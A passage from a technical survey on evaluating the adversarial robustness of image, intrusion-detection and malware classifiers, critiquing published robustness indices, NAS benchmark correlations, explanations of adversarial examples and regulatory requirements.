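times as much as an attack built for it would. If the signs agree on 60% of the inputs, the reused attack has a fifth of its full effect, and if they agree on half, it has none. The second classifier could be just as fragile as the first and still pass the test.

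Mądry and colleagues found evidence of this in real networks by comparing the input gradients of separately trained MNIST networks on the same images. The gradients of two copies with standard training were somewhat correlated. After adversarial training with FGSM, the correlation was much weaker, and adversarial images made on one copy fooled the other less often.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes testing a defence on adversarial images made on the original model as a common practice, but one that can make the defended model look robust just because its weaknesses differ from the original's. The ImageNet transfer tests by Awad and colleagues show the same error with larger images and newer architectures. Robust target models did far better on images made on standard-trained models than on images made on other robust models.

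Saved adversarial images are useful as an extra attack alongside a fresh one, but not as a replacement for it. If a saved image fools the model where the fresh attack failed, that error counts. In the table, the saved images reduced the standard-trained network's accuracy to 0%, while the direct attack left it at 3.5%, so the direct attack was slightly too weak.

The FGSM row shows that a weak attack can also make adversarial training look less useful than it is. One step was too few to expose most of the standard-trained network's errors, so the difference was only 23.4 points. Going from seven to 20 steps reduced the advantage, because the standard-trained network's accuracy was already close to zero while the adversarially trained network's could still fall. An evaluator can't assume that a weak attack affects both models equally or always favours the same one.

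### A full comparison on Fashion-MNIST

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a small comparison that follows most of the procedure. It uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Durgule trained the same small network, with two convolutional layers, in three ways. One version was trained on ordinary images only. The other two were trained adversarially with 20-step PGD, one at an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2, with equal weight on the loss for ordinary and attacked images.

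Durgule then attacked each network directly with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts and counted an image as broken if any start succeeded.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked, budget 0.1 | Attacked, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points and raised accuracy under attack at that budget by 73.0 points. At 0.2, the gain was only 8.4 points and the network failed on nine in ten images, which testing only at the training budget would not have shown.

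Training at 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.6 points and raised accuracy at the larger budget by nearly 60 more. It also raised accuracy at 0.1 by 2.3 points compared with training at 0.1. That difference is larger than the sampling error on 10,000 images, but it may not come from the training budget. Durgule decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on unmodified images, which wouldn't detect robust overfitting. Durgule also trained with three random seeds, but the table gives only one value for each network and no spread between seeds.

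The main weakness is that the test attack is almost the same as the training attack. It uses the same loss, number of steps and relative step size, and only the extra starts make it stronger. The large differences in the table would probably remain under a stronger attack, but the 68.24% and 75.26% could be several points too high. On MNIST, a similar dataset, a gradient-free attack found errors that every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack had missed.

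### What the path of an attack does and doesn't reveal

Durgule mainly asked whether the progress of an attack shows how robust a network is. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule recorded the loss, the gradient and the predicted label at every PGD step. The attacks used one random start and, in the published analysis, a budget of 0.1.

The loss rose quickly on the standard-trained network and slowly on both adversarially trained ones. After 20 steps, the average losses of the two adversarially trained networks were 0.388 and 0.440, a difference of about 12.5%, yet their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule also measured how closely successive gradients aligned, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust network trained at 0.2.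 Durgule concludes that neither loss nor gradient alignment separates more robust models from less robust ones, and that the number of steps before the first error does so much better.

The comparison shows less than it seems to, because the loss curves and the accuracies come from different budgets. Durgule recorded the curves at 0.1, where the two networks have almost the same attacked accuracy, so one would expect similar losses. The step count has the same problem. The accuracies in the table imply that about 85% of correctly classified images survive the attack on one network and 89% on the other. The step count also records whether an image ever fails, so it partly repeats attacked accuracy. Comparing the loss curves at 0.2 would be a fairer test.

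The evaluator still has to run the attack at every budget that matters, because similar-looking attacks at one budget are weak evidence about accuracy at a larger one. The poorly aligned gradients are also a reason to test the network trained at 0.2 with an attack that doesn't use gradients, because PGD may miss errors if the network's gradients keep changing direction.

### An intrusion detector with a third label

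Comparisons outside image classification often change more than the training. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) studied detectors that label records of network traffic as normal or as an attack. Alatawi used eight methods to alter malicious records until they fooled one neural network, then tested the altered records on 15 detectors, including that network. An altered record succeeded if the detector labelled it normal. The average success rate was 0.56, and it fell to 0.25 after Alatawi retrained the detectors on a mixture of original and altered records.

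(The paper describes this as a reduction of 44.46%, but a fall from 0.56 to 0.25 is a reduction of about 55%. The abstract gives yet another starting rate, 0.41.)

Alatawi tested the retrained detectors only on altered records generated from the original neural network, not on new attacks against the detectors themselves. The same shortcut made the CIFAR-10 network look almost immune, and here the detectors had the further advantage of having been retrained on records altered by the same eight methods on the same network. Alatawi acknowledges this and limits the conclusions to transfer attacks. The figure of 0.25 may be a reasonable estimate for an attacker who has never seen the new detector and still prepares attacks on the old neural network, but we can infer little from it about an attacker who adapts.

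Retraining also changed the task. The original detectors labelled records "normal" or "attack", while the retrained ones had a third label, "adversarial", for altered malicious records. A detector can therefore lower the success rate by learning to recognise traces left by the eight methods, without getting better at telling malicious traffic from harmless traffic. Those traces are easy to find. Alatawi trained a separate classifier to identify which method had altered a record, and it was right 97% of the time and almost perfect on four of the eight methods, including FGSM and PGD.

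An extra label is a legitimate defence, since a security team would want an alarm for either "attack" or "adversarial". But an attack on such a detector has to avoid both labels, and the old records were made to avoid only one. A fair comparison would treat the two as the same label when scoring, then search for changes that make each retrained detector classify a record as "normal". Many of the detectors consist of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so the search would need attacks that query the detector. Alatawi's set already includes two such methods, but they were used only against the neural network.

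Attacks on the best defence in the study, an ensemble of retrained tree-based models, succeeded 3% of the time. Seven of the eight methods never succeeded, and the eighth succeeded 27% of the time. Without testing new attacks, we cannot tell how much of this resistance comes from robustness and how much from recognising familiar alterations.

Alatawi also combines the results into a Robustness Index. Balanced accuracy is the average share of each class that the detector gets right, and macro-F1 is an average over the classes of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The index is

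$$\frac{\text{balanced accuracy} + \text{macro-F1} - \text{attack success rate} + 1}{3}.$$

A detector that labels all traffic as an attack would have an attack success rate of zero, because nothing would pass as normal. On Alatawi's test data, its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 and its macro-F1 about 0.23, giving an index of 0.58. Such a detector would be useless, yet its index is not far below the original detectors' average of 0.68. The retrained detectors' average of 0.80 isn't directly comparable with 0.68, because two of the index's three terms cover three classes for the retrained detectors and two for the originals.

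### An index higher than clean accuracy

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, also report a Robustness Index, but theirs is the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3:

$$\frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3} \text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

They trained small neural networks to recognise phishing websites from 30 features and malicious network traffic from 42. They rescaled every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.3 allows each feature to move by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For adversarial training, they generated FGSM examples with a budget of 0.05 and added a number equal to 20% of each batch.

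| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Index under FGSM | Index under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Standard | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Phishing | Adversarial | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Network traffic | Standard | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Network traffic | Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The last row can't be right if the index is an average of attacked accuracies, since none of them can exceed clean accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 0.73, an index of 0.92 would require an average accuracy above 0.92 at the other nine budgets, so the attack would have to correct the network's mistakes.

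The network may have learned to read the correct label from the FGSM change, as the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network did. A calculation error or a different set of test inputs could also explain the result. The index would have stayed at or below 0.73 if every input the network got wrong before the attack had counted as an error.

PGD also appears weaker than FGSM in every row, which is a warning sign of a faulty attack. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the way projection and rescaled features interact, but their settings offer a simpler explanation. They ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01, so if it started from the original input, it could move each feature by at most 0.1, and projection would have had no effect at budgets above that. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM moved features three times as far, which would explain why the standard phishing model had an accuracy of 0.30 under FGSM and 0.72 under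 PGD.

The rise from 0.61 to 0.71 on the phishing data is possible, but it was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it is weak evidence of robustness. Five sixths of the index comes from budgets larger than the training budget, so the average gives little idea of what happened at 0.05. To find out whether adversarial training helped, the evaluator would need PGD with steps large enough to cross the allowed region, and a separate accuracy for each budget.

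### Stating the difference

A useful statement of the result gives the points gained under attack, the clean points lost, and the budgets at which the gain holds. For Durgule's network trained at 0.1, it could read:

At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts from 0.00% to 72.98%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.61% to 86.02%. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack was 8.35%.

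Bunzel reports the clean loss and the robust accuracy separately because a single number would hide how much of each a model has, as the two security indices illustrate. Someone choosing a model still has to weigh the two figures against each other, and how to weigh them depends on how often attacks happen. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

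The break-even point is easy to calculate. Let $G$ be the points gained under attack, $C$ the clean points lost and $q$ the share of inputs that an attacker alters. The adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall if $qG > (1-q)C$, which means

$$q > \frac{C}{C + G}.$$

| Adversarially trained model | Test budget | Clean points lost | Points gained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
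| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7.9 | 42.3 | 16% |
| Durgule, trained at 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 73.0 | 7% |
| Durgule, trained at 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 40% |
| Durgule, trained at 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 75.3 | 9% |
| Durgule, trained at 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 68.2 | 10% |

Few systems face an attack on 16% of their inputs. But an error that an attacker causes may be far more harmful than an ordinary one. If it does $k$ times as much harm, $G$ in the formula becomes $kG$. With $k = 10$, the break-even share for the CIFAR-10 network falls from 16% to about 2%.

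The gain from adversarial training is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. If the standard-trained model's accuracy under attack is zero, as in Durgule's study, a stronger attack can lower only the adversarially trained model's score, so the reported gain is an upper bound on the true one. If both scores are above zero, a stronger attack could raise or lower the gain.

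## What an undefended model's score does not predict

Attacking a standard-trained model measures how easily that model fails within one threat model. The resulting score gives little information about how much adversarial training would help, why the model is fragile, which future inputs are at risk, or how likely a real attack is.

### Forecasting the benefit of retraining

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. To do less of it, a developer could train several architectures the ordinary way, attack them all, and adversarially retrain only the most robust one. Two benchmarks cover the same architectures, so comparing them can test this idea.

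The architectures come from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image classifiers used to study the automated design of networks. They share one layout and differ only in a block that repeats throughout the network. The block has six connections, each of which applies one of two kinds of convolution, averages neighbouring values, passes its input on unchanged or passes nothing on. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, which produce 6,466 distinct networks.

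Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked standard-trained networks for all 6,466 architectures in a benchmark. Each architecture has one network for each of three datasets, which makes 19,398 networks. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels. They used FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, Auto-PGD with 100 steps and Square Attack with 5,000 queries, at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

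Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, trained the same architectures adversarially on the same three datasets. They are a different group from the one that trained the vision transformer. They used seven-step PGD at 8/255 for 50 passes through the data and repeated everything with three random seeds, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. They then attacked the trained networks with FGSM, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack.

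Wu and colleagues compared the two sets of results with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the architectures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows how well each score of the standard-trained networks predicts PGD accuracy after adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with attacks at 8/255.

| Score of the standard-trained network | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
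|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 |

Clean accuracy predicts the final ranking best, and the score under the strongest attack in the table predicts it worst. The published correlations imply that a linear fit on clean accuracy alone explains 94.1% of the variation in rank. Adding the PGD score raises this only to 94.6%, but adding the FGSM score raises it to 96.7%, so the weak attack does supply some extra information.

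The 0.970 figure probably overstates how useful clean accuracy is as a guide, because the collection includes some very poor architectures that do badly under any kind of training and are easy to rank. Wu and colleagues report that the clean and robust rankings of their adversarially trained networks agree well near the bottom but less well near the top, where a developer would choose.

### Why the PGD score forecasts so badly

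One likely reason is the floor effect. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard-trained networks score near zero under PGD at 8/255, and call such data uninformative. They were trying to predict robustness from untrained networks, and their predictions stopped matching the benchmark's scores as Auto-PGD and Square Attack got stronger. They conjecture that the floor explains this mismatch, and it is also only a conjecture that it explains the 0.382.

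The floor is probably not the whole explanation, because scores are well above zero at a budget of 1/255. The best architecture in the benchmark of Jung and colleagues has 54.02% accuracy under Auto-PGD at that budget. But the architectures they found by searching for the highest clean accuracy averaged 94.65% on clean images and only 18.74% under this attack. Since high clean accuracy is associated with high robustness after retraining, ranking architectures by Auto-PGD at 1/255 would apparently put some of the best candidates far down the list. Both datasets are public, so anyone could check this by recomputing the correlation at small budgets.

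The two groups also ran PGD differently. The formula that Jung and colleagues print pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which is a poor method when any misclassification counts. But they used the default settings of a software library whose usual version of PGD raises the loss on the correct label, so the formula may not describe what they ran. Whichever version they used, the PGD and FGSM rankings of their standard-trained networks have a correlation of only 0.487. For the adversarially trained networks the correlation is 0.998, so the choice of attack hardly affects how those networks rank.

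Evidence also suggests that the PGD ranking of standard-trained networks depends on the dataset as well as the architecture. Jung and colleagues found that rankings under multi-step attacks were barely correlated across three datasets, and some of the correlations were negative. After adversarial training, the rankings agreed closely.

### Later checks

Newer work uses the adversarially trained benchmark but does not seem to repeat the comparison with standard-trained models. *TRNAS* (2025) rechecked the benchmark's best architecture and found small differences due to random seeds, such as a PGD accuracy of 48.1% instead of 48.2%. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of automated network design, still recommends the benchmark as a common framework.

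In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) tested the forecast on a different kind of architecture in a small experiment. They used an evolutionary search to design a network that would resist FGSM after standard training, then compared it with an older design, NSGA-Net. They trained each network ten times with each training method. The accuracies under attack in the table count only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

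| CIFAR-10 result | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Standard training, FGSM, L-infinity 8/255 | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Standard training, PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Standard training, PGD, L2 0.5 | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack, L-infinity 8/255 | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial training, two AutoAttack components, L2 0.5 | 60.79% | 70.98% |

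Under the L-infinity norm, the network with the better FGSM score was less robust after adversarial training, while clean accuracy predicted the order correctly. Under L2, the attack scores predicted the order correctly and clean accuracy did not. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings affected the result, because they used the same settings for both networks although NERO-Net has about eight times as many weights. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports a contrasting case, where one architecture had the highest accuracy under attack after both standard and adversarial training. Both studies tested too few networks to show how often an undefended model's score predicts its robustness after adversarial training.

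Training settings make it harder to predict a model's robustness after adversarial training from its undefended score. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that minor changes to the architecture and training scheme significantly affected robustness. A developer could therefore choose the right architecture and still get a less robust model than expected.

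A short run of adversarial training may predict an architecture's robustness after full adversarial training better than any attack on a standard-trained model. *RobArch* (2023) compared a fast version of adversarial training with the full procedure, and both ranked the three architectures it checked in the same order. The rankings might differ for architectures that need other training settings. In *Robust Principles* (2023), two modern designs, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, did relatively badly under fast adversarial training, which the paper attributes to differences in optimiser, learning rate and data augmentation.

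### The score doesn't identify the cause

Researchers still disagree about why standard-trained image classifiers are so fragile. In the best-known account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Standard training rewards accuracy, so the network learns to use these patterns along with more robust ones.

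Let the class $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the image, which Ilyas and colleagues call a feature. The feature is useful but not robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

The earlier example based on work by Tsipras and colleagues has features of both kinds. The strong input matches the class 95% of the time, so its first average is 0.9, and an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can lower it only to 0.3. Each weak input has a first average of 0.3, which the same attacker can lower to −0.3.

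The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain information about real classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard-trained network assigned it to the next class on the list, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture that still obviously showed a dog was now labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It got about 44% right, when guessing would give 10%. A network that had learned only from what a person could see in the training images would have labelled ordinary dogs "frog", so this one must have learned from the alterations.

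This shows that adversarial changes can contain useful patterns, but not that they always do. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network without transferring to others, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the fragile patterns lose most of their usefulness for networks trained in other ways, such as by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. The patterns may therefore be closer to shortcuts that suit one style of training than to general facts about what dogs and frogs look like.

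Several other accounts also predict a low score. In the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, the small effects of many inputs add up, and no special patterns are needed. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for some simple problems, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of inputs. On that view, models are fragile because they were trained on too little data.

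Ford and colleagues (2019) connect adversarial examples to ordinary mistakes on noisy images. Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the boundary between classes is flat, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, about 24 times this distance. A classifier can therefore classify 99% of heavily noised images correctly and still have an error within the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

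A more recent proposal attributes adversarial vulnerability to overlapping features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have separate directions for, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. An attacker could exploit this by slightly changing many features that interfere with an important one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis report that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they tested only whether adversarial training changed superposition, so it is less clear that superposition causes the vulnerability there.

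These accounts can all be partly true, and they suggest different remedies, from collecting more data to training on noisy images. An attacked accuracy of 0.00% is compatible with all of them, so to tell them apart researchers have to intervene, as Ilyas and colleagues did when they relabelled the training set, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as each account predicts.

### Which new inputs are fragile

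Attacked accuracy is an average over a test set, so a user can't tell from the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10's 67.31% whether the next image is vulnerable to attack. The user could find out by attacking that image, using the predicted label in place of the unknown correct one. But this takes over 5,000 passes through the network per image, which is too slow for most live systems.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, looked for a warning sign that takes a single pass. They used the logit margin, the gap between the network's two highest raw scores, and asked whether it ranks images in the same order as their distance from the nearest change of label. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two images,

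$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2),$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the distance in the input and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the logit margin.

In a two-class linear classifier, an input's distance from the decision boundary is always proportional to its score. In the three-input example, the L-infinity distance is the score divided by 3.5, ignoring the limits on valid inputs. In a deep network, the rate at which an attack can reduce the logit margin can differ from image to image. Suppose one image has a margin of 4 that an attack can reduce by 100 per unit of distance, and another has a margin of 6 that it can reduce by 300. Their distances from the boundary are 0.04 and 0.02. An attack with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, succeeds only on the second image, even though its margin is larger. A threshold that flags low margins could not flag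 the second image without also flagging the first.

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a logit-margin threshold can perfectly separate fragile from robust images at every budget if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

They then measured how close real models come to this ideal, using 19 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks. For the WideResNet with 67.31% attacked accuracy, it was 0.74, so the two rankings ordered about 87% of pairs the same way.

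On that network, a threshold low enough to miss only 5% of the fragile images also flags 17.6% of the robust ones. If a third of a system's inputs are fragile, the threshold would flag about 43% of all inputs, and roughly three quarters of those would be fragile. The threshold could be a sensible way to decide which images get a slower check. A flag means that a small change to the image could alter the prediction, not that the prediction is wrong.

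The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold flagged more than 80% of their robust images. One of them has an attacked accuracy of 63.89%, higher than most of the others, so high accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee a useful warning sign. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network that uses the classifier's internal features to estimate distances. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, though the thresholds still flagged 51% and 33% of the robust images.

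An evaluator therefore has to check margin consistency on each model before relying on it, and the check requires an attack that can find the nearest error on most test images. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB without limiting the size of the change. If FAB overestimates any distances, the result is distorted, although the robust accuracies implied by its distances were close to AutoAttack's. Their test images came from the same source as the training data, so the correlation may not hold for other inputs. An attacker who knows about the check could also look for altered images with large margins.

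The method suits adversarially trained models better than standard-trained ones. Ngnawé and colleagues note that distances may mean little for a model with zero attacked accuracy, because every input is close to an error. For such a model, a perfect detector would flag every input at the usual budget.

### From a vulnerable model to a successful attack

A white-box score leaves out most of what determines whether somebody will attack a system and succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker alters one input in 1,000, finds a working change one time in five despite a query limit, and gets past a second check one time in ten. The attacker would then cause one harmful error per 50,000 inputs, even if the classifier's accuracy under attack is zero. A determined attacker would try to raise all three rates, but the classifier's score does not measure any of them.

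Physical conditions make many attacks harder. An attacker fooling a camera can't set each pixel, and the change has to survive different distances, angles and lighting. But in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible and not held to a small norm limit, so an evaluation at 8/255 would not have measured this attack.

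Misreading a frame also doesn't necessarily cause a crash. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors in a complete simulated driving system. None made the car break a traffic rule. A driving system tracks objects over many frames, so the attack has to work at the distances where the car decides to brake. They then designed an attack that accounted for the car's motion, which raised the rate of violations by around 70%.

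A malicious program must still run after the attacker changes it, and a network connection must still follow the protocol. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements for the attacker's changes: they must be available in practice, preserve what the program does, look plausible and survive any preprocessing. A gradient step that moves 42 traffic features independently may produce a combination of values that no real connection could have, so an evaluation that allows such steps can make the classifier look more vulnerable than it is.

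The score can also miss dangerous attacks, because adding unused material to a program is easy and may change many features by far more than a small norm budget allows. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied a commercial antivirus product that used machine learning and found that it rated files as safer if they contained text from a particular video game. They appended that text to 384 malicious files, and close to 90% of them got past the classifier.

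### How attackers behave

Reports of real attacks mostly describe simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial image-based detector. The attackers used tricks such as blurring, cropping or covering a company's logo, which required no knowledge of the model's weights. In a case catalogued by the security organisation MITRE, criminals used a hijacked phone camera to feed prepared videos to a Chinese tax system's face-recognition check, and issued false invoices worth about $77 million.

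This evidence over-represents crude attacks, because defenders can study only the attacks they notice, and a subtle change that fools a detector may never reach an analyst. Companies also have reasons not to disclose successful attacks. Still, attackers have little reason to compute gradients while blurring a logo is enough to fool a detector, and a company with limited money should probably fix that weakness first.

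The usual reply is that security tests should also cover better attackers. A deployed model may stay in use for years, its weights can leak, and attack software is free to download. AI agents can already adapt attacks to published defences. A worst-case test is useful because its result doesn't depend on guesses about the attacker's skill.

However, such a test covers only changes within its budget. The phishing pages and the padded malware fall outside the usual budgets, so a model could do well under AutoAttack and still fail against them. Anyone evaluating a real system needs a worst-case test and a separate test of the low-effort methods that attackers already use.

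### What the law and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or controlling borders, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

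The article does not specify a norm, budget, attack or minimum score. It provides for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. An attacked accuracy could support a provider's claim about prevention, but it does not measure detection or response. The wording seems to allow a provider to protect a fragile classifier by other means, such as limiting access or having a person check its decisions, if that suits the risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, so a provider could report the attacked accuracy and its threat model there.

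The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so providers should check which date now applies to their system.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark. It gives organisations a common vocabulary for describing attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by when they happen in the system's life. It discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion, all of which reduce accuracy or require more computation. Its most specific advice for evaluators is to test any proposed defence against strong adaptive attacks.
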